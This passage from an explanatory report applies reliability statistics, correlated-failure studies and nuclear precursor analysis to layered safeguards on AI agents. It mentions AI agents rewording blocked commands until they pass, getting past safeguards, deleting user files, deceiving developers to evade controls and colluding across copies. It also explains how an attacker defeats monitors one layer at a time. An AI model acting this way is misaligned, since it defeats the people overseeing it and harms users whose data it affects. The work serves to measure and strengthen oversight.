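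Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide methods among versions for certain systems that need only one working version. For majority voting among three versions, they found no simple rule that works without conditions nobody can check in practice. The theory also can't be used to predict whether two particular methods tend to fail on different cases. To find out, the company would have to run both layers on the same commands and compare which ones each layer misses.

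### Testing independence with 27 programs, and again with 48

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independent failure. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not weed out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared 241 output values with those of a reference program.

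The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post, calculates from the individual failure rates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. In the experiment this happened on 1,255 cases, and on two of them eight programs failed at once. One program from California failed on 936 cases, including all 323 on which one program from Virginia failed. If their failures had been independent, the chance that they would share even one failed case would have been about one in four.

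Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. This fits the idea that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and the students also gave similar answers when asked which parts had troubled them most. Knight and Leveson also suggested that ordinary testing may tend to catch unusual mistakes and miss common ones. If that happens with AI monitors too, testing and correcting each one thoroughly may make them more accurate but also make their remaining errors more alike.

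Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and it showed only that the reliability of multiple versions may be lower than independence predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli argue more broadly, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. An experimenter would need to run several billion cases to check a claim of one joint failure in a billion.

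AI coding agents have made it easy to repeat the experiment. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. The models came from several companies and included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. Forty-eight of the programs passed the 200-case screening and went on to a million tests. More than half never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. One program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for roughly three-quarters of that expected overlap. Among the programs written in Rust, two or more failed together on 419 cases, when only 5 were expected.

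Changing the programming language or the agent software did little to stop programs from failing on the same cases. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Most shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, many agents used the circle that passes through all three, which is often larger.

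Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues simulated majority voting for every set of three programs, and the mean number of failures per million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three. The worst set failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting removed errors that only one program made, but not mistakes that two of the three shared. The evidence comes from one specification and one program per combination, and the models' training data overlap, so a different task could give a higher or lower figure.

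### Do language models make the same mistakes?

A monitor that reads commands is more like a language model answering questions than like a missile program. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and how 349 models answered 12,032 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% on the second, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

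These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often two monitors fail together. A monitor that can only allow or block a command has just one way to miss a harmful one, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would make two models appear to share an error when both were right. The results are good evidence that models from different companies share weaknesses, but they don't give a value of ρ for two monitors.

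*Error consistency*, an older measure, comes closer. It takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong and subtracts the share expected by chance. For instance, two independent models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions. Dividing the excess by the largest possible excess gives a score that equals the correlation ρ when the two models are equally accurate. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities each model assigns to the answers. Across 130 models, they found that the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of similarly accurate models from other developers.

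Question difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend, although Eckhardt and Lee's result makes it an obvious candidate. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. They leave the cause open, and report that the trend is stronger among models given extra training to follow instructions.

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether the written answers of 39 others were correct, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of that could reflect accuracy, since capable models resemble each other and also give more correct answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from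 the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

Kim and colleagues found a similar bias, which arises because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. The judge therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider. It also underrates more accurate models, because it marks them down where they are right and it is wrong.

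In the running example, the same kind of mistake could both create the demand on the monitor and make the monitor fail. Suppose the agent sends out customer records because it mistakes them for test data. If the monitor is a similar model, it may make the same mistake. With the invented hard and easy cases used earlier, a monitor that misjudges 10% of all commands would misjudge 32.5% of those that a similar agent got wrong. A test on harmful commands that people wrote for the purpose might never reveal this difference. The evidence for the effect is still indirect, since both studies are correlational and used quiz questions, and developers have since replaced many of the models in them. A company could measure the effect by testing its monitor on commands that its own agent has misjudged.

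### Comparing seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai ask the same question about techniques for making a model safe in the first place. They consider seven techniques and seven *failure modes*, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Developers may be unwilling to accept a technique's cost or the loss of performance it brings. A model's abilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims. Several AI systems may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may cause bad behaviour in many other areas. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. A model that behaves well in training may behave dangerously in new situations.

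| Technique | How it works | Failure modes that apply, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model rates outputs using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
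| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not act | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks into parts for AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the results | 2 |

Training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization have the same six failure modes, which include all five that apply to training on human feedback. On this analysis, a developer who uses all three gets little variety in failure modes. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, bad behaviour in new situations, which applies to every technique except Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering.

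The table records Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but their text warns that the systems working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both.

The number of failure modes that two techniques share also doesn't measure how correlated their failures are. Two techniques that share six rare failure modes may fail together less often than two that share one frequent failure mode. The failure modes differ in kind too. A technique may be absent because developers declined to pay for it, or it may be in place and fail on a hard case. Most of the seven techniques also make demands rarer, so they are not strictly layers. The comparison is more useful as a list of conditions to test. In Eckhardt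 and Lee's terms, these are conditions under which θ may be high for several techniques at once. The comparison doesn't establish how high θ is or how often those conditions occur.

### When an adversary chooses the case

All these calculations average over a fixed mix of cases. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page for the agent to read can choose the case, and will prefer one that gets past every layer. The risk then depends on the highest joint failure probability the attacker can find. In the worked example, a hard command gets past all three layers with probability 0.55³, or about one in six. If the attacker sends only hard commands, 24 attempts a year produce about four incidents, compared with 0.4 from the ordinary mix.

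An attacker can make layers fail together even if they fail independently on ordinary cases. Suppose three automated layers each miss a fixed 10% of harmful commands, independently of one another. One harmful command in 1,000 then gets past all three. An attacker who tries harmful commands at random needs about 1,000 attempts to find one, but can then resend it, and all three layers will miss it every time.

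The search is much shorter if the attacker can tell which layer stopped each attempt. The attacker should need about ten tries to find a wording that gets past the monitor, ten more to adjust it so that it also gets past the next layer, and another ten to get it past the last one. This assumes that each adjustment leaves the earlier ones intact. The attempts for each layer then add up instead of multiplying, so ten layers take about 100 attempts instead of ten billion. An AI agent with no malicious intent carries out the same search when it keeps rewording a blocked command until something works.

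OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues from this that one very secure layer can be better than many weak ones, because a capable attacker can aim at the weakest point of each. A commenter replied that safety engineers do not treat this as a choice, since even a strong barrier can fail and should have another behind it. OscarD answered that limited budgets force a choice. The better choice depends on how the layers perform against the attacker's best attempt, not an average one. If each of ten weak layers independently stops that attempt 10% of the time, it gets past all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a single layer that stops it 90% of the time is much better. But weak layers that an attacker cannot test separately, or that raise an alarm after a few failed attempts, can be far more effective than one would expect from their individual miss rates. To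 estimate the risk from an attacker, the company should have skilled testers try to get a command past all the layers together and record how many attempts they need.

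## What a record of near misses shows

If the company in the running example has never had a serious incident, it cannot calculate the rate of serious incidents by counting them. It can estimate the rate of near misses from its log, but it also needs the probability that the remaining layers fail during a near miss. Its log contains much less information about that probability.

### Updating the rate of partial failures

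Suppose near misses arrive as a Poisson process at an unknown constant rate λ. Before looking at the log, an analyst describes the plausible values of λ with a gamma distribution of shape a and rate b, as in the earlier comparison with the Pólya process. Its density is proportional to λ^(a − 1) e^(−bλ). If the log then contains n near misses in t years, the probability of that record is proportional to λⁿ e^(−λt). By Bayes' theorem, the updated distribution is proportional to the product of the two:

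λ^(a + n − 1) e^(−(b + t)λ)

The updated distribution is also a gamma distribution, with shape *a* + *n* and rate *b* + *t*. Its mean is the expected rate given earlier, (*a* + *n*)/(*b* + *t*). In effect, the analyst treats the starting assumptions as a record of *a* near misses in *b* years and adds the *n* near misses observed in *t* years.

With the invented values used earlier, a = 3 and b = 0.5, a year with 12 near misses raises the expected rate from 6 a year to 10, with a 90% probability that the rate is between 6.2 and 14.6. A company more confident in its starting estimate, with a = 30 and b = 5, would also start with an expected rate of 6 a year but would raise it only to 7.

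Twice as many sessions should produce about twice as many near misses, even if safety hasn't changed. So if the company's use of the agent is growing, the t in the formula should be the *exposure*, the number of sessions or actions over which the company counted near misses, instead of the number of years.

### The rule of three

The same update works for serious incidents, but with a count of zero the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumptions. Suppose one analyst starts with a = 1 and b = 1, an expected rate of one incident a year, and another starts with a = 1 and b = 20, or one every 20 years. After a year without an incident, the first expects 0.5 incidents a year and the second 0.048, which is still about a tenfold difference.

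An upper bound that needs no starting assumptions comes from asking which rates would make the quiet record surprising. If incidents arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). This chance is 5% when λt = 3.00, so the 95% upper bound is

λ ≤ 3/t

By the *rule of three*, if no incidents occur in T years, the 95% upper confidence bound on the incident rate is about 3/T a year. The bound is about three incidents a year after one year without an incident, and 0.3 a year after ten. The rule also applies to trials. If a layer has handled n demands without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/n when n is large.

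The bound is the highest rate at which a record with no incidents would still have a 5% chance, not a best guess. It holds only if the company would notice an incident and the hazard is constant. If half of all leaks of customer records go undetected, a year with no known leak is compatible with up to six leaks a year. If failed layers stay failed and k is 3, a year with no incident is compatible with up to 6.3 layer failures a year. At that failure rate, the hazard at the end of the year would be 4.6 incidents a year instead of 3.

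### Twelve near misses and one untested layer

Suppose that in one year 12 harmful commands got past the monitor and the reviewer, and the sandbox stopped all of them. The rate of serious incidents is the product of two quantities:

incident rate = rate of commands that reach the sandbox × chance that the sandbox fails on one of them

About 12 commands a year reach the sandbox, and it has handled 12 without a failure. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate, q, solves (1 − q)¹² = 0.05, so the sandbox may still fail on up to 22% of the commands that reach it. (The shortcut 3/n gives 25%.) Multiplying 12 commands a year by this bound gives up to 2.65 serious incidents a year.

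The rule of three gave a bound of 3 a year without using the near misses. The small improvement to 2.65 is illusory because it comes from treating 12 as the exact rate. If commands reach the sandbox as a Poisson process and the sandbox fails on each with the same probability, then the commands it stops and the commands it lets through form two independent Poisson processes. Counting the first therefore gives no information about the rate of the second. A company with 120 near misses and no incident would get a tighter bound of 2.5% on its last layer's failure probability, but multiplying by 120 again gives a bound of almost 3 incidents a year.

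Near misses therefore help only when the company knows something else about the last layer. If engineers send 300 test commands directly to the sandbox and it stops them all, q is below 1%, and 12 near misses a year imply at most about 0.12 incidents a year. Replacing the 12 with its 95% upper bound of 19.4 raises this to 0.19. Combining the log with the tests thus gives a bound 15 times lower than the one from a quiet year.

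The test commands have to resemble the ones that reach the sandbox. In the earlier example with hard and easy commands, the sandbox missed 10% of a random sample but 51.5% of the commands that reached it. An engineer who tested it on random commands would predict 1.2 incidents a year from 12 arrivals, when the true figure would be 6.2. The best test set is the company's own near misses and variations on them.

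### How the US nuclear regulator scores partial failures

American nuclear plants have the same problem on a larger scale. Their layers of safeguards exist to prevent core damage (the overheating and destruction of the reactor's fuel), which has hardly ever happened. But the NRC has a detailed model of each plant, which it uses to estimate how close each recorded failure came to core damage.

The idea came from a review of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first attempt to calculate a commercial plant's accident risk from the failure rates of its parts. In 1978 the reviewers recommended applying the same analysis to potentially significant events as they occurred. According to *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024), they did so partly because they were unsure whether the study had included every sequence of failures that could lead to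 an accident. The NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

The programme uses the reports that operators must file by law when a safety function fails or a plant departs from its licence. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, calls compliance "virtually absolute", because inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe. NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how Idaho National Laboratory checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power, a shutdown with complications or the failure of a safety system. About 85% of reports meet none of the criteria and are not analysed further. An analyst studies the rest. If a simple calculation cannot rule out a serious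 risk, the analyst changes the plant's model to match what happened and calculates the probability of core damage.

This probability has two versions. If an event such as a loss of outside power required the safety systems, the analyst calculates the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance of core damage given that event. The analyst treats equipment that failed as failed, and assigns equipment that worked or was never needed its ordinary chance of failing. If equipment was out of action but no such event occurred, the analyst calculates how much the outage raised the probability of core damage over its whole duration.

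The running example, with 24 demands a year and three layers that each fail on 10% of them, illustrates both. A command that gets past the monitor and the reviewer before the sandbox stops it scores 10%, because only the sandbox was left to prevent an incident. During a 30-day monitor outage, about two demands should arrive, and each would have a 1% chance of becoming an incident instead of 0.1%. The outage therefore scores about 1.8%, the added chance of an incident, even if no harmful command arrives.

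An event is a *precursor* if it scores at least 10⁻⁶, one in a million. NRC's web page *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* defines an "important" precursor as one that scores at least 10⁻⁴ and a "significant" one as one that scores at least 10⁻³. If a plant's own score for a permanent loss of its normal means of cooling exceeds 10⁻⁶, as it does at some plants, that score becomes the precursor threshold for events that call on the safety systems. The higher threshold keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

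Under this rule, an event at one plant can count as a precursor while a higher-scoring event at another does not. In March 2024 a transformer fire at the Waterford plant shut down the reactor and cut outside power to half of its safety equipment. The event scored 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so it was not a precursor. Four months later a loss of outside power at South Texas scored 4 × 10⁻⁶ and did count as a precursor. The number of precursors is therefore not a reliable way to compare plants.

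### Outages that overlap

Two equipment outages that are minor separately can be dangerous when they overlap. The NRC calls this a "windowed event". In one of its examples, an emergency diesel generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it had been inoperable since the previous test. For five days of that month, the plant's other generator was down for maintenance. The analyst scores those five days with both generators unavailable and the rest of the month with one unavailable.

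In the running example, suppose the monitor is down for 30 days and an engineer leaves the sandbox open for five of them. Scoring these as two separate outages gives a total of 2.1%. Including the overlap raises it to 4.7%, because only the reviewer could have stopped a harmful command during those five days. The length of the overlap also matters. At Watts Bar in May 2024, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one half of an emergency cooling system while the other half was out for maintenance. The plant lost the whole function, but the operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC judged the event to be of very low significance.

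Analysts can miss overlaps in three ways. They search other reports from the same plant for at most a year back. They may finish before the plant files the report that would have revealed the overlap, although they run a new search for that later report. And operators usually do not have to report the failure of one unit in a system that has several, so some outages go unrecorded, although inspectors' reports catch others. Analysts can also count an outage twice. The plant models already include the average chance that a component is out for maintenance, so an analyst who adds a known maintenance outage has to remove that average first.

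### Seventy-four precursors, two of which carry most of the risk

*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors. Plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and the remaining 24 yielded nine precursors. An inspection uncovered the tenth, for which the plant had filed no report. The ten were mostly latent failures. Eight were outages lasting from 92 days to a year, and most of these involved an emergency diesel generator. Only two of the ten have a numerical score. The rest have a colour band that in most cases covers a factor of ten.

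From 2015 to 2024 there were 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, or about 67 times as much per event as the other 72. A company that only counted its near misses could overlook the few that carry most of the risk. The total is also uncertain because it depends so heavily on two events, and two events in a decade are compatible with a long-run average anywhere from about 0.4 to 6.3 a decade.

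Hunter found no statistically significant increase in any category and took this as a sign that the plants' risk management is effective. So few events are weak evidence for that conclusion. Even if the total had risen by almost half, from 30 in the first five years to 44 in the second, a simple comparison would not have been significant, because a constant rate would produce a difference at least that large about 13% of the time. Diesel generator failures produced 16 precursors in the last three years, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history, and this increase was not statistically significant either.

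The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list is from Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, in 2002. Leaking nozzles had damaged the lid of the reactor vessel, which could have caused a larger leak. Two other faults could have defeated the response to that leak. Debris could have clogged the sump from which the emergency pumps draw water, and the pumps might have deteriorated when they recirculated that water. Staff discovered the three conditions on different dates, but they had existed at the same time. Their combined score was 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170.

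The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. A separate NRC paper on fiscal year 2025 found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant qualified as an "abnormal occurrence", a category that includes any precursor with a score of 10⁻³ or more.

Sattison thinks the programme has focused too narrowly on scores, partly because it started so soon after Three Mile Island, when people wanted to know how close other plants had come to an accident. He would also rank types of precursor by how often they occur. The NRC's own list gives his view some support. In September 1977 a pressure relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an event that scored only 10⁻³. A stuck-open relief valve was part of the Three Mile Island accident 18 months later, and similar valves stuck at Crystal River in 1980, at Davis-Besse again in 1985 and at Turkey Point in 1986.

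### Fixed ratios between minor and major accidents

A company without a plant model might prefer to estimate its rate of serious accidents by counting small ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. If such a ratio held everywhere, this method would work, and preventing small accidents would prevent serious ones in proportion. The belief that small incidents and serious ones are linked is still common. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, in its annual report (RAIB, 2026), writes that "a string of near misses will ultimately lead to an accident". Under a constant hazard, any system that runs for long enough will have an accident, with or without near misses, and the statement doesn't indicate when.

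In the model where each demand tests the layers afresh, halving each layer's failure probability raised the number of near misses per incident from 270 to 1,140. The ratio can also change when the layers stay the same. In the earlier example, 10% of harmful commands are hard to catch and 90% are easy. If better training stopped the agent from ever producing the easy ones, near misses would fall by 63%, but serious incidents would fall by less than 1% because nearly all of them come from hard commands. A manager who assumed a fixed ratio would wrongly conclude that serious incidents had also fallen by 63%.

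In real records, the ratio of higher-scoring to lower-scoring precursors does seem to change. In Sattison's figures, 17 precursors from 1984 scored at least 10⁻⁴ and 16 scored between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. In 1995 the numbers were one and nine. Sattison warns against reading trends into these figures because the NRC kept changing its methods. The screening and the main models stayed much the same from 1988 to 1992. The share that scored at least 10⁻⁴ was between 21% and 26% in four of those years, but 50% in 1991. Even this is not conclusive, because chance would produce this much variation about 8% of the time.

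Road transport has a larger set of data, but from a less independent source. Trucknews' *Lytx report shows crash severity easing, but minor collisions on the rise* gives figures from Lytx, a company that sells safety technology to vehicle fleets. In 2025 minor collisions increased by 5% while severe crashes per mile fell by 4%, so a forecast of severe crashes based on minor ones would have got the direction wrong.

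### Adding up the scores

A precursor score is the estimated chance that one event would have ended in an accident. Adding the scores together and dividing by the years of operation gives a rough estimate of the accident rate. The programme's first report, *Precursors to potential severe core-damage accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), used much the same method. It identified 169 precursors among about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. According to Sattison, the resulting estimate was 2.3 × 10⁻³ cases of core damage per reactor per year. An NRC summary gives a range of 1.7 × 10⁻³ to 4.5 × 10⁻³, with major contributions from the Three Mile Island accident, an instrument failure at Rancho Seco and a cable fire. A letter from NRC (1983) describes the report as controversial because the estimate was so high. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, led the most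 extensive review of the report.

Simply adding the scores counts the same risk repeatedly, even when every score is correct, because an accident passes through several stages and the method scores events at each one. The table applies the method to a year of the running example, with 24 demands and three layers that each fail independently on 10% of them. The true incident rate is 0.024 a year.

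| What stopped the command | Times a year | Score | Times a year × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor | 21.6 | 0.1% | 0.0216 |
| The reviewer | 2.16 | 1% | 0.0216 |
| The sandbox | 0.216 | 10% | 0.0216 |
| Nothing | 0.024 | 100% | 0.0240 |
| Total | 24 | | 0.0888 |

The total is 3.7 times the true rate. A threshold that excluded the first row would reduce it to 2.8 times the true rate. The company can avoid the overcount altogether by picking one stage and scoring every command that reaches it in the same way, whatever happens to the command afterwards. For example, 2.4 commands get past the monitor each year, and each then has a 1% chance of getting past the other two layers, which gives a rate of 0.024 a year.

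The first report may have counted some failures twice in another way, because it estimated the failure probabilities of safety systems from the same operating records that supplied the precursors. A chance cluster of generator failures would then have added precursors and raised the score of every other precursor that depended on a generator.

The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, a fourteenth of the earlier one. Sattison reports that better equipment, extra protection and less coupling between failures explain the lower risk. But the first period had three very large events and the second had none on that scale, so some of the difference could be luck. Annual reports still add up the scores as an index of total risk from year to year. This use is safer because a total that is too high by a roughly constant amount will not create a false trend.

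### Scores are only as good as the plant model

A precursor's score is calculated from a model of what could have gone wrong next, so it leaves out any sequence missing from the model. The first models covered only four kinds of initial event and had one standard version for each of the two main reactor types. Events often did not fit these models. In 1990 analysts identified 28 precursors, along with 53 potentially significant events that they found impractical to analyse or had too little information about.

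Current models are much more detailed but still have gaps. Coyne reports that the NRC has 67 models, covering every operating American plant, and that only 23 include fires. A fire has the highest score on the NRC's list of significant precursors, 4 × 10⁻¹. It started at Browns Ferry in 1975, when an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables that controlled two reactors. Where a model lacks fires, the analyst has to judge their importance from other studies. The routine scoring of equipment outages has included earthquakes only since 2018 and high winds only since 2020.

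Checking the models against the precursor record is also hard, because analysts use the models to select the events in it. NRC (1999) noted that boiling-water reactors had fewer precursors than their share of the country's reactors. This agreed with risk studies that found them less prone to core damage, partly because they have more ways to inject water. But a model that includes those extra ways will also score an equipment failure lower at a boiling-water reactor than the same failure elsewhere, so fewer events will reach the threshold. The agreement would appear even if the extra systems were less reliable than the models assume.

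The events that analysts cannot fit into a model may be the most useful check on it. Sattison makes this point, and one of the programme's official aims is to feed such discoveries back into the models. For the company in the running example, a near miss that surprised everyone deserves more attention than another of a familiar type, even if the surprising one has a lower estimated score.

### Dependence between layers, and a reply using copulas

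Scores also depend on how the remaining equipment would have performed in an accident, but most of the evidence comes from tests and ordinary operation. An accident can bring heat, flooding or confusion that makes a pump or an operator less reliable, and the sandbox in the running example must handle harder commands in a near miss than in a routine test. It is therefore too optimistic to assume that the failure probability in an accident equals the one measured in tests, but analysts who treated the two as unrelated could not use the test results at all.

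Yi and Bier (1998), in *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis*, propose a middle course. They argue that a safety system's failure probabilities in normal and accident conditions will generally differ but are almost certainly correlated, because the same components are at work in both. To express this they use a *copula*, a function that joins two separate probability distributions into a joint one:

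F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

F₁ and F₂ describe what the analyst believes about each failure probability separately, and the copula C describes how closely the two are related. The analyst can change the assumed dependence without changing F₁ or F₂. When the analyst applies Bayes' theorem, evidence about one condition can also change the belief about the other, by an amount that depends on C.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the sandbox's failure probability is either 1% or 20%, with equal chances, both in tests and in real near misses. The expected value is 10.5% in each. It then stops 20 test commands out of 20, which lowers the estimate for tests to 1.3%. The estimate for real near misses depends on how likely the two are to match:

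| Assumed link between tests and near misses | Expected failure probability in a near miss |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
| They match with 80% probability | 5.0% |
| They always match | 1.3% |

With an 80% link, no number of successful tests can bring the estimate for near misses below 4.8%, because there is always a one-in-five chance that the tests are misleading. At 12 near misses a year, that is still more than one serious incident every two years. To get the estimate below 4.8%, the company has to make its tests more like real near misses.

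Yi and Bier demonstrate the method on hypothetical data, so they show how to apply an assumption about dependence consistently, but not where to get that assumption. Data from accident conditions could settle which assumption to use, but operators hope to avoid those conditions. The choice of copula matters as well as the strength of the dependence, because two copulas with the same overall correlation can differ in how often both failure probabilities are very high at once, which is the case that leads to accidents.

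### Failures that nobody recorded

Every estimate so far depends on the log being complete, but even nuclear regulators miss events. The NRC's paper on fiscal 2025 includes a medical event at a Kansas City hospital in fiscal 2023 that staff did not recognise as a possible abnormal occurrence until July 2025. A company monitoring its own AI agent has no resident inspector, and no law requires it to report events.

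*Capture–recapture* is a way to estimate how many cases are missing. Ecologists developed it for counting animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later see what fraction of a second catch is marked. To apply it to failures, the company needs two detectors that search the same sessions separately, such as an automated scan and a team of human auditors. Suppose the scan finds 40 partial failures and the auditors find 30, with 20 in common. The auditors found 20 of the scan's 40, so they seem to find half of all failures. Their 30 should then be half of the total:

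N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the detectors found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different failures, so about 10 of the estimated 60 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a 95% interval for the total runs from 50, the number already found, to about 70.

The calculation assumes that the second detector is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first one found it. If both tend to miss the same kinds of failure, the estimate is too low. If there were another 40 or even 400 failures that neither the scan nor the auditors could recognise, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 20, and the company would still calculate a total of 60.

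This can happen even when each detector catches some failures of every kind. Suppose two detectors each find 95% of easy failures and 45% of hard ones, and one failure in ten is hard, as in the earlier example of monitors. Of 2,000 failures, each detector would find 1,800 on average, and both would find the same 1,665. The estimated total is 1,946, which suggests that both detectors missed only 11. The true number is 65, about 60 of them hard. The method therefore understates the number of unseen failures by a factor of six, and most of those failures are the kind most likely to become a serious incident.

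If the detectors specialise in different kinds of failure, they will overlap less than independent ones and the estimate will be too high. An overlap of 10 instead of 20 would double the estimated total to 120. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, and two very different detectors will usually find more failures between them than two similar ones. Secretly planting known failures directly measures how many each detector catches, but only for the kinds of failure that somebody has thought to plant.

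## AI incidents as near-miss data

The US nuclear regulator can score a partial failure because plants must report it, inspectors check the reports, and the regulator can use a model of each plant to work out which safeguards remained. Nobody has all of this for AI. The closest AI equivalents to precursor reports are detailed accounts like those published in 2026 by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. These accounts describe agents that got past safeguards or acted where there were none.

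### What a usable record contains

The record of each event should name the harm that the layers exist to prevent and describe what every layer did. "Failed" and "held" are not enough categories, because staff may have switched a layer off, or an earlier layer may have stopped the command before it got that far. Analysts will overrate a layer if they count it as having held when the command never reached it, and underrate it if they count it as having failed when it was switched off. The second error also leads them to miss the decision to switch it off.

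The record also needs the dates when the event happened, was discovered and became public, which can be months apart. The log needs an exposure figure and an estimate of how likely an event is to be noticed and reported. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and investigates incidents, wants outside researchers to establish some of this after each incident. According to The Decoder, its questions include which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and whether copies of a model colluded. Collusion affects the count because a hundred runs that work together are closer to one event than to a hundred.

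### Near misses, issues and hazards

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused harm (a harm event) or could have caused it (a near miss). They call a condition that could lead to an incident an issue. The sandbox that an engineer left open in the running example would be an issue, so a system that collects only incidents would omit it. No definition was generally accepted as of July 2025, and Wei and Heim don't claim that theirs is ready for practical use.

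"Could have caused harm" is also broad. It can include a harmful command that the monitor stopped, because the command could have done harm if the monitor had missed it. If the monitor faces 24 such commands a year and misses 10% of them, the broad definition gives about 24 near misses a year, while a definition that requires at least one layer to fail gives about 2.4. Two companies with identical safeguards could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of ten because they use different definitions.

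The best-known public databases, such as the AI Incident Database, rely on voluntary submissions from the public. Wei and Heim find that these databases often lack the information needed to learn from an event and have little support from industry or government. The OECD runs a monitor that labels events in press reports as incidents or hazards. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), which is partly AI-generated, counts as an incident because users lost data. Entries like this can alert a company to a type of failure, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them because journalists and users cannot know how many sessions ran without trouble.

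### Whether reporting rules cover near misses

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025. China's rule concerns illegal content. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which the Act as passed defines by results that a near miss does not have, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. California's law, as passed, mostly covers events that cause injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Neither the EU nor the California law would normally require a report of a command that a sandbox blocked.

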